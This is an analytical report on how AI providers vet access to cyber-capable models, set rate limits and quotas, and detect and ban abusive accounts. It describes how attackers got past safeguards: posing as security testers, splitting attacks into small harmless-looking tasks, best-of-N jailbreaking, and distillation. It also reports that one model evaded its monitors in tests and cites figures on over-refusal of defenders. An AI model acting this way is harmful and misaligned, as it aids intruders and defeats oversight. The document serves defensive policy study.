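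The 95% figure is good news for OpenAI's approved customers, some of whom had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, but it would be alarming if the requests came from criminals. The test compares models on a set of requests and involves no real customers, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI approved the right organizations or how quickly OpenAI would notice one doing work it wasn't approved for.

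A model that answers a request may still not do it well. In another of OpenAI's tests, which asked models to find flaws in a codebase and write a report about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw in a browser's code into a full attack.

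The results also depend on which requests are tested. Forlini reported that in a different cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore went along with about 41% of the requests in one OpenAI test and completed 1.5% in another, so the two sets of requests must have been very different. OpenAI chose the August requests itself, and its announcement doesn't state how many there were.

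How often a model goes beyond the limits a tester sets is more useful for judging its safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported figures on this that OpenAI published in November. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI recommends for deployment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within the approved scope in 99.93% of tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had answered 95% of requests in August, did so in 94.49%, meaning it went outside the scope about once in every 18 tests. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope every time.

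These are also OpenAI's own tests, and IBTimes Australia noted in November that independent verification was limited. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, has come closest to providing an outside evaluation. It tried Red models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the relays protecting electrical equipment. OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests. But Dragos is also a partner of OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), and it tested the models, not the vetting. No outsider appears to have published a test of the vetting, for example by submitting false applications to see how many OpenAI would approve.

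### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic divides its customers more simply. It sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted partners in a program called Project Glasswing as Mythos. Anthropic announced the program in April 2026 with an early version, Claude Mythos Preview. In May, it was still limiting that model to about 50 partner organizations, according to TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news*. The technology site Neowin contrasted this with OpenAI, which had opened its own security model to thousands of developers.

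A short list of members is easier to check. If a provider wrongly approves one applicant in a thousand, a program with 50 members will probably contain no impostor, while one with 5,000 will contain about five. But a small program leaves out most of the people who protect computer systems. Some unauthorized use of Mythos Preview also occurred despite Anthropic's short list.

Anthropic's split is easy to understand, since partners get what the public version's safeguards hold back. The safeguards on Fable are therefore very important, because anyone who defeated them would have roughly what a Glasswing partner has. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was little more capable than the ordinary model. It has since moved towards giving Red customers more capability as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't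 refuse, so someone who got past Astra's safeguards would still have the weaker tool.

According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Google kept the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind separate access in September, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Three competing companies now take a similar approach, though they differ over how many people to let in.

Vetting might also help in fields other than security. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk as well as in cybersecurity, according to the system card, which reports its safety testing. Daybreak covers only security work and leaves other safeguards in place, so it doesn't help a vaccine researcher who keeps running into the biology filters.

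A program for biologists would need different evidence. A hospital can prove that it may test a server by showing that it owns it, but a virologist has no comparable proof, so a provider would have to look at her institution, her laboratory's safety practices and what she plans to make. The benefits of early access would also arrive more slowly, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before it protects anyone, whereas a software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw.

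### Getting to the flaws first

OpenAI's main argument for these tiers is that defenders should get to search for software flaws before attackers have equally strong tools. It expects many other companies to offer similar abilities soon, some in open-weight models that nobody can restrict. When a defender finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safe from that flaw. If defenders search first, attackers should have fewer unfixed flaws left to exploit.

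On 11 May, the day OpenAI launched Daybreak, Google reported the first case it had found of criminals using AI to build an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack would have let them bypass the second login step on a popular administration tool, but Google warned the maker before they could use it widely, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak the Same Day Google Confirmed the First AI-Built Zero-Day* (2026). The case makes early access for defenders more urgent, and it suggests that access tiers can slow attackers down but can't keep such abilities from all of them.

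OpenAI's best evidence for its argument comes from GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed them all as high severity. They also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million.

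These results show what a strong model can do for defence, but OpenAI's own staff got them. OpenAI could have searched the code and sent the fixes to the maintainers without giving outside customers access to the model. Outside access matters more for private software that OpenAI cannot search, such as the hospital's records system.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. By early November OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, and ETV Bharat reported that work on others was still under way. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the owners had already patched everything, which seems less likely. Eric Parizo, an analyst at Cernivera Research, told TechTarget that most organizations still test and install patches largely by hand. He expects attackers to benefit first from any new technology, because defenders "perpetually have more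 on their plates". If he is right, a head start of a few months would help an understaffed hospital much less than it would help Cisco.

### Who gets left out

According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against an ongoing intrusion, but they refused to help, so the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model. A trusted-access program would have helped only if Hugging Face had already been a member, because a company can't wait for a review during a break-in. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

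Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Even Blue members have to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one that refuses them as much as it refuses anyone else. The complaint is fair, though it is strongest where open-weight models come close to OpenAI's. If Astra is well ahead of them, the attackers are also using a weaker model.

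Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, makes a different objection in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). He accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start. But those companies depend on open-source software, and many of the volunteers who maintain it have no security budget. They will be "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools" without access to the same tools. O'Shei would prefer to make the software more secure instead of screening customers.

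OpenAI has tried to address this objection with funding and free help. It offers selected open-source maintainers free credits and conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, though maintainers still need time to check those fixes. It has also backed a program, worth $1 billion, that makes access cheaper for public agencies and operators of essential services that are short of money. Individual maintainers can apply for Blue but not for Red, and a volunteer project with no company behind it may struggle to qualify as an enterprise.

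Defenders in poorer countries may find it harder to qualify. The early users that OpenAI names for GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, all American organizations. OpenAI's rules don't exclude small organizations, so a bank in Malawi can apply. But it may have no specialists to describe in the application and would struggle to show that it strengthens the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, although it probably needs the help more than Cisco does. OpenAI's announcements and help page don't include the number or locations of the applicants it rejects.

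That criterion also fits badly with what OpenAI promised in April. The company wrote that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to automate the process over time. An automated check can match a face to a passport, but judging whether a firm would strengthen an ecosystem takes a person, who for now is an OpenAI employee.

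The company also has a commercial stake in who gets access. It sells security products, which it regards as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and it decides which other security firms may build on its strongest models. Axios has called OpenAI and Anthropic "cybersecurity's kingmakers". There is no evidence that either has rejected an applicant for being a competitor, though a rejected firm would find it hard to tell. The Daybreak help page lists what a customer should send to Support when OpenAI blocks a defensive request, but it does not describe how to appeal a rejected application.

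## What do rate limits and usage quotas prevent?

OpenAI decides separately which models a customer may use and how much it may use them. A hospital approved for a stronger model still has limits on how fast its software can send requests and how much it can spend in a month. Providers set most of these limits to share scarce computing capacity among customers. The limits also hinder misuse, but only the kinds that require many answers.

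### A bucket that refills

Anthropic enforces its API limits with a method called the token bucket. Each request uses up one permit from a bucket, which Anthropic refills at a steady rate until it is full. A request fails if the bucket is empty.

Suppose the contract firm has a limit of ten requests per minute, with a bucket that holds ten permits and gains one every six seconds. If the bucket is full and the firm's software sends twelve requests at once, ten go through and two fail. One of the two can go through six seconds later, and the other six seconds after that. If the software then sends nothing for half a minute, it has five permits. After a full minute it has ten, and waiting longer adds no more because the bucket is full.

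If the bucket holds *C* permits and gains *r* per second, a customer can make at most *C* + *rt* successful requests in any *t* seconds. For the contract firm, that is 10 + 10 = 20 in the busiest minute and ten a minute after that. A cruder method would count requests and reset the count at the start of each minute. The firm could then send ten requests in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. The bucket would reject the second ten because it gains only a third of a permit in two seconds.

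A provider can also use rate limits to prevent short bursts of requests. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so three requests sent together can trigger an error even if the customer sends nothing else that minute.

Some requests are thousands of times longer than others, so providers also count tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. These are different from the permits in a token bucket. Anthropic has separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and a customer who reaches any one of them has to wait. It mostly doesn't count cached input, which the customer has stored for reuse. OpenAI counts the estimated length of the request or the maximum length the customer has set for the answer, whichever is larger.

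Both providers also restrict how quickly a customer's usage can grow. Anthropic may refuse requests that go too far above an organization's recent peak, even if they are within its ordinary limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached a million input tokens per minute should increase usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half.

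### What the limits allow in a day

Monthly limits cap spending. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they buy more credit. A customer who has bought $5 of credit in total can use up to $500 a month, and one who has bought $500 can use up to $200,000. Anthropic assigns organizations to tiers based on usage history and account standing. It may start new organizations in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the published ones, as a precaution against fraud and abuse.

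These were some of the standard limits at the end of November 2026:

| Provider and tier | Model | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 input, 400,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Fable 5.2 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 input, 800,000 output | $200,000 |
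| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Opus 5.5 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 input, 2,000,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | Astra, Sol, Terra | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI, Grow | Astra, Sol, Terra | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

An agent that reviews code around the clock might send six requests a minute, each with 50,000 tokens of code and notes, 80% of them cached. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the agent uses 60,000 uncached input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per minute. Anthropic's Start tier would allow eight such agents to run at once on Fable 5.2, or 33 on Opus 5.5. The limit on requests would allow more than 600 agents, so it hardly matters here. OpenAI's estimate apparently includes cached text, in which case its Build tier would allow only three.

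The monthly cap is much tighter. The agent reads 86.4 million uncached tokens a day. At an assumed $5 per million, these tokens alone cost $432 a day, so the agent reaches the Start tier's cap early on its second day. The Scale tier's $200,000 cap would pay for about 15 agents all month, although the per-minute limit on Fable 5.2 would allow 66. Customers on either tier can ask for more.

### Limits that follow the supply of computers

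People who pay a flat monthly fee for Claude have a different set of limits. Until August 2025, the main one reset every five hours. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits from 28 August. One covered all models and another covered Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025).

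Anthropic introduced the limits mainly because of Claude Code, its coding agent. In the notice, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), the company wrote that some customers were running the agent day and night, and that one had used "tens of thousands" in model usage on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that Anthropic also complained about customers who shared accounts or resold access because this "affects performance for everyone", so the misconduct was partly a capacity problem.

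The weekly limits were still generous. Anthropic estimated that most customers on the $200 plan would get 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was enough to run one agent nonstop and often a second. The Opus allowance was roughly one person's working week. Anyone who ran out could buy more at API prices. Limits that customers can pay to exceed help ration computing capacity, but they do little to stop a dangerous customer who can afford more usage.

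In 2026 the limits rose and fell with the supply of computers. For two weeks in March, Anthropic doubled subscribers' usage limits outside the busy hours, which its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) defined as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. The same month, it tightened the limits during busy hours. A model is equally dangerous at any hour, so limits that depend on the time of day can only be meant to manage load.

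In May, Anthropic signed a deal for all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits this and other recent deals for doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits, ending the busy-hour reduction for Pro and Max plans, and raising API limits for Opus models. Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for the summer, then replaced that in September with a permanent 25% increase. A customer who started with 100 units a week had 150 over the summer and 125 afterwards. Reece (2026), a blogger, concluded after several readings that the announcement was "actually bad news".

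OpenAI's limits have also risen. In 2025 it raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens per minute to 500,000, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a thread on its developer forum. One user replied that a single call could fail under the old limit. The lowest paid tier now gets a million tokens per minute on Astra, a family whose flagship OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, and the same on Sol and Terra. OpenAI would presumably have given Astra a lower limit if it relied on rate limits, rather than refusals, filters and vetting, to keep attackers from using it.

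Anthropic sets lower limits for Fable than for Opus. It doesn't explain why, and the reason may simply be that Fable takes more computing power to run.

Preventing abuse is part of the reason for usage limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit in October for verified accounts on its $200 plan. Newer accounts keep it until they complete verification, which Anthropic says is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. The weekly limits stayed the same for everyone.

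### Which harms need many answers?

Rate limits and usage quotas reduce a harm only if it grows with the number of answers a user gets, so they do little to stop someone who needs only ten answers.

Finding a way past a model's safeguards may take thousands of attempts, and a usage cap slows that search. But someone who succeeds can share the method with others, who won't need thousands of attempts.

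A scammer who sends everyone the same letter needs only one answer from the model, but writing a different 300-token message to each of a million people takes 300 million output tokens. The rate limit on Anthropic's Start tier would let Claude Haiku 5.5 write all the messages in twelve and a half hours. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, they would cost $1,500, three times the tier's monthly spending cap. The cap would therefore slow the scammer more than the rate limit would, though the scammer might respond by spreading the work over several accounts, at some expense.

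Large fleets of agents are easier to restrict, because an agent needs the model at every step. A thousand agents like the code reviewer would use 60 million uncached input tokens a minute, which is 15 times the Scale tier's limit for Fable 5.2 and six times its limit for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI applies its limits to whole organizations, so it can't tell from a customer's total usage whether the customer's chatbot has a thousand ordinary users or one who is automating a scam. It advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for each of their own users, and to consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

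Distillation is the clearest case of a harm that needs a large volume of requests, and researchers have measured how large. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a copier by two numbers. The query budget is the number of requests the copier can make, which depends on money, quotas, rate limits and the provider's monitoring. The data budget is the number of different questions the copier has to ask. A quota lowers the query budget but does not affect the data budget.

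Libon and colleagues' experiments used 5,231 maths problems. A customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, which allows 4,000 requests per minute, could send that many in under two minutes. If each answer took 1,000 tokens, the output limit on Fable 5.2 would extend the job to 52 minutes.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested whether more queries produce a better copy of a model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one, using four methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. With more queries, the copy's accuracy stayed about the same with one method, rose slightly with another and fell with the other two. With 10,000 queries, two of the methods also produced copies that sounded much less like the original.

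The number of requests needed to copy a model's skill depends on the skill. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small models covered the arguments in legal opinions significantly better after training on as few as ten documents summarised by a larger model, and the gains had almost levelled off by 1,000. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five commercial models scored 10,000 documents for which passages readers would notice, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the scores matched the strongest of the five. That took 10,000 requests to each model, a tenth of the limit of 100,000 that Anthropic sets for a single batch.

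In chemistry, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) increased the number of training examples from 50,000 to 360,000, and the score on the target tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers used their own specialist model, so no provider's quota applied. But if each example took 1,000 output tokens, a customer on Anthropic's Start tier could collect all 360,000 from Fable 5.2 in two and a half days. The monthly spending cap would stop the customer sooner, since the job would cost $1,800 even at $5 per million tokens.

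Quotas are therefore a weak defence against someone copying one narrow skill. They probably work better against a company trying to copy most of a frontier model's abilities, which should take far more examples. These experiments were too small to test that, and all trained small models on a limited range of tasks.

### What heavy users lose

Honest heavy users of a model look much like abusers on a usage chart. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic announced weekly limits in 2025, many developers complained that it was punishing them for what a few people had done. Others accepted that the company had little choice.

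Even the heaviest use can be legitimate. In September 2026, a user on OpenAI's community forum reported that a security scan had launched so many parallel workers that it used up a week's allowance in about 44 minutes. Another reported using up a week's allowance in eight hours. Nobody has verified either claim, but scanning code for flaws is work that OpenAI wants defenders to do.

Subscribers also have to trust the provider to measure their usage correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic gave subscribers on most paid plans a free reset of their limits after fixing faults that had overcounted some subscribers' usage. It didn't disclose how many accounts were affected or for how long, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026).

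A customer can protect some of its work by dividing its allowance. In Anthropic's example, an organization with 40,000 input tokens per minute limits one workspace to 30,000, so a runaway program there leaves at least 10,000 for the rest of the organization.

### Lowering the caps in an emergency

A provider that discovers large-scale misuse could lower its caps while it investigates. O'Brien and colleagues include frequency limits in their toolbox for this reason. The provider only has to change a number, which it can change back the next day, and customers keep their accounts and keys. It can also lower caps before it knows which accounts are responsible, whereas it has to identify those accounts before it can revoke them.

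Suppose a provider learns that someone is distilling its model and needs six hours to find the accounts. With a limit of 100,000 output tokens per minute, each account could collect 36 million tokens in that time. Cutting the limit to a tenth would reduce that to about 3.6 million.

The same cut would reduce Fable 5.2's input limit on the Start tier to 50,000 tokens per minute, too little for even one of the code-reviewing agents. For heavy users, a deep cut is close to a shutdown. Lowering caps makes sense as a first response to distillation or a runaway fleet of agents. If a single answer could cause the harm, the provider has to change its filters or withdraw the model.

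The provider can spare some honest customers from lower caps by applying them only to accounts it knows little about. Anthropic's October rule for its $200 plan already does this by giving verified accounts one fewer limit than new accounts. Anthropic also put a temporary cap on Fable 5 when the model returned after a government order.

In March 2026, Anthropic temporarily lowered its usage caps during busy hours because of load, not misuse. According to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), an Anthropic engineer announced the limits on social media but the company's official accounts did not, and the reviewer thought many users might never find out. Quiet changes might be useful against a distiller, who would have less warning, but a hospital whose software has just slowed down needs to know why. Although a provider can undo a cap in minutes,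 these limits lasted until May, when Anthropic had secured more computers.

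## How are abusive accounts found and cut off?

Abusive accounts can be hard to find because the evidence may be scattered over weeks of requests that each look harmless.

### From a blocked request to a suspect

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the filter stopped every exchange about the application, but investigators kept looking because the work was meant to take place at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. By the end of the month they had banned all the accounts they had connected to the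 platform, but its operator returned within days.

Filters work best when users reveal their purpose. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for supplier lists, tender documents and price quotes. An honest buyer might want any of these, but together the requests were part of a scheme to get European goods to Russia despite trade controls.

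Providers therefore also look for patterns across many requests. Someone in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh wrote a program that repeatedly asked Claude for the same batch: 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions to go with them. They used 29 Claude accounts in turn. Anthropic expects them to open more, and has built detection around habits like this.

Investigators can also link accounts that share equipment or internet addresses. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to find a second group of accounts behind a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents. A shared address alone is weaker evidence, since many unrelated people may use the same commercial privacy service.

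Tracing links between accounts can lead to accounts that were never used for anything dangerous. Anthropic connected nine accounts to Russian freelancers who were building a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. That was probably fair in the drone case, because the group was also evading the ban on use from Russia. A customer whose only connection to an abuser was a shared office network would have much stronger grounds to complain.

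AI companies get some leads from outsiders. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier abuse, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, who track the Russian mercenary group, helped Anthropic find a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source of leads for services covered by EU law on online platforms.

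Someone then has to decide which suspicions are right, which is difficult because abusers are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 10 million users are planning attacks, and an automated system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 attackers and about 100,000 honest users. Banning everyone flagged would shut out about a hundred honest users for each attacker. An investigator can read the flagged exchanges together and notice details such as the military institute.

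A model can also misbehave without the customer intending it. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for this whenever the model uses tools, for example to run a program or browse the web, and says the monitoring takes significant computing power. Astra evaded its monitors in some tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so, so the company can't assume that monitoring will catch everything.

### What each step stops

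Once a provider suspects an account, it has several options short of a ban.

| Step | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer or halted task | One request, or the step an agent was on | The account, which can try something else |
| Warning | Nothing directly | Everything, and the user now knows that the provider has noticed |
| Lower limits or stricter refusals | Volume, or the riskier requests | Misuse that is small or looks ordinary |
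| Revoked key | Programs that use that key | Other keys in the same organization |
| Suspended or banned account | All use through that account | Other accounts that the same person controls |
| Ban on an organization | All its users, projects and keys | Organizations the provider hasn't linked to it, and all earlier answers |

The milder steps suit cases where the provider isn't sure an account is abusive. For example, Astra applies stricter refusals to users OpenAI has flagged, so a wrongly suspected user still has a working account.

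Revocation takes effect at the next request, so an answer already under way may still finish, but an agent fails the next time it calls the model. Software that the agent has already installed on another computer doesn't need the account's key and keeps running.

Banning an account may not disable software already built with the model. In one case from 2026, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform runs on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the use of Claude for further development, but it acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform itself. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built simulation tools that work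 without it. By contrast, a commercial tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still at the pilot stage when Anthropic banned the account building it, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the tool's later stages on real targets.

Anthropic doesn't try to take back the answers its model has already given to ordinary subscribers it bans. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose subscriptions are banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. This is fair to someone banned by mistake, who could otherwise lose a year of work, but it presumably also lets a guilty user download every conversation.

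### Ten days in September 2025

The best-documented case is a spying campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their system split each attack into small technical tasks, each harmless-looking on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit a flaw.

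Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after the attack had gone on long enough to trigger its systems. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any team of people could type. Over the next ten days, investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organizations where they thought it appropriate. Anthropic disclosed the case on 13 November.

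The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. In one intrusion, Claude copied account details from a database, created a hidden account for getting back in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Banning a Claude account does not remove a hidden account like this from a victim's server. Evidence also suggested that the group had passed lasting access to other teams.

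In Anthropic's example, Claude took two to six hours to empty a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human attention. At that rate, an account that stayed open for the whole ten days could have done at least 40 such jobs one after another. Ten days is also only the part of the delay that Anthropic disclosed, since it didn't say when the campaign started.

Banning accounts one by one alerts the group behind them, which may then switch to accounts that investigators haven't found. Waiting to ban them all at once might remove more of the operation, but the theft of victims' data would continue in the meantime, so Anthropic was probably right not to wait.

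The defenders were also lucky that Claude made mistakes. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Attackers with a more accurate model would waste less time checking.

Anthropic said afterwards that it had expanded its detection and was working on ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier, but some abuse still took weeks to catch in 2026. In May, Anthropic found that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had sent thousands of messages over several weeks, planning experiments to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals. The delay mattered less because biology filters on its stronger models had confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards but also less knowledge. Anthropic thinks these models mostly helped with clerical work, data analysis and study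 planning. In another case that year, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks.

### What a count of bans measures

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Earlier figures come from the 2025 and January 2026 editions of that report and from *Platform Security* (2025). No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign against unexplained bans, relays the appeal figures for late 2025.

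| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the six months before. It banned about 63,000 a day, so software must have made most of the decisions. The published totals don't show why bans increased. Claude may have had many more users, Anthropic may have got better at detecting abuse, or someone may have been opening fake accounts in bulk.

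One person can hold many accounts, so the number of banned accounts can overstate the number of people banned. The person in Bangladesh accounts for up to 29 bans, and the Iranian spyware developer used free accounts in 16 separate organizations. If a banned user opens a new account and loses that too, the total rises although the provider has kept nobody out.

Anthropic's total of banned accounts also mixes very different offences, such as using Claude from an unsupported country and planning attacks. The company banned 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. It based an analysis of cyberattacks on 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Unless the 832 were a small sample, the attackers who worry governments are a tiny fraction of the total.

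A count of bans leaves out abusers the provider missed, so a falling count could mean that abuse has declined or that abusers have learned to hide. To judge how well enforcement works, an outsider would want to know how long the worst accounts stayed open and how many banned users came back. Anthropic provides some of this information for individual cases but not for its bans as a whole.

### Mistakes and appeals

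Anthropic overturned at least 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. That is about 0.4% of all bans, but only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If the accounts that didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those that did, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. This is surely too high, because someone with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users don't appeal either, perhaps because they don't expect an answer. The true number is somewhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and the published figures don't narrow it down much.

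The rise in the reversal rate from 3.3% to 10.6% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

A banned user has to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and the company promises to reply as soon as it can. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users face "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a platform to look again. It calls for every appeal to bring a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access. This is advocacy rather than measured evidence, but the demand for a reason is sensible.

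Explaining why an account was cut off can help an abuser as well as an honest user. If a provider tells a scammer that it noticed identical batches of 15 headlines, he will change the batches. A provider could state which rule it believes the user broke and roughly when, without describing how it detected the violation. An honest user could then at least answer the accusation.

Mistakes do more harm when the ban covers an organization. In several of its cases, Anthropic removed the organization along with the account. That makes no difference when the organization has only one member, but removing a hospital because of one employee would cut off every nurse and every program that uses the model. Unless the hospital itself is behind the misuse, the provider could suspend only that user and ask an administrator to investigate.

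### Customers who want nothing kept

A provider can compare this week's requests with last week's only if it has stored last week's, but many companies have zero data retention agreements that prevent this. The operator of the chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking, and after the May bans those users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same kind of agreement.

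When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic said in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it would keep requests and answers for 30 days, even when customers used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This changed nothing for ordinary chat subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

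Some abuse can't be recognized from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't link the failed attempts to each other or to one that succeeds.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

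These protections did not satisfy many banks, hospitals and law firms. Some work under strict rules about who may see confidential legal papers or reports on drug safety. For others, letting a new company hold their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic also faced competition on this point. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which does not need stored requests, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

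In September, Anthropic offered a compromise it had worked out with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The Stack noted that customers choose where the data is stored but can't opt out of the monitoring.

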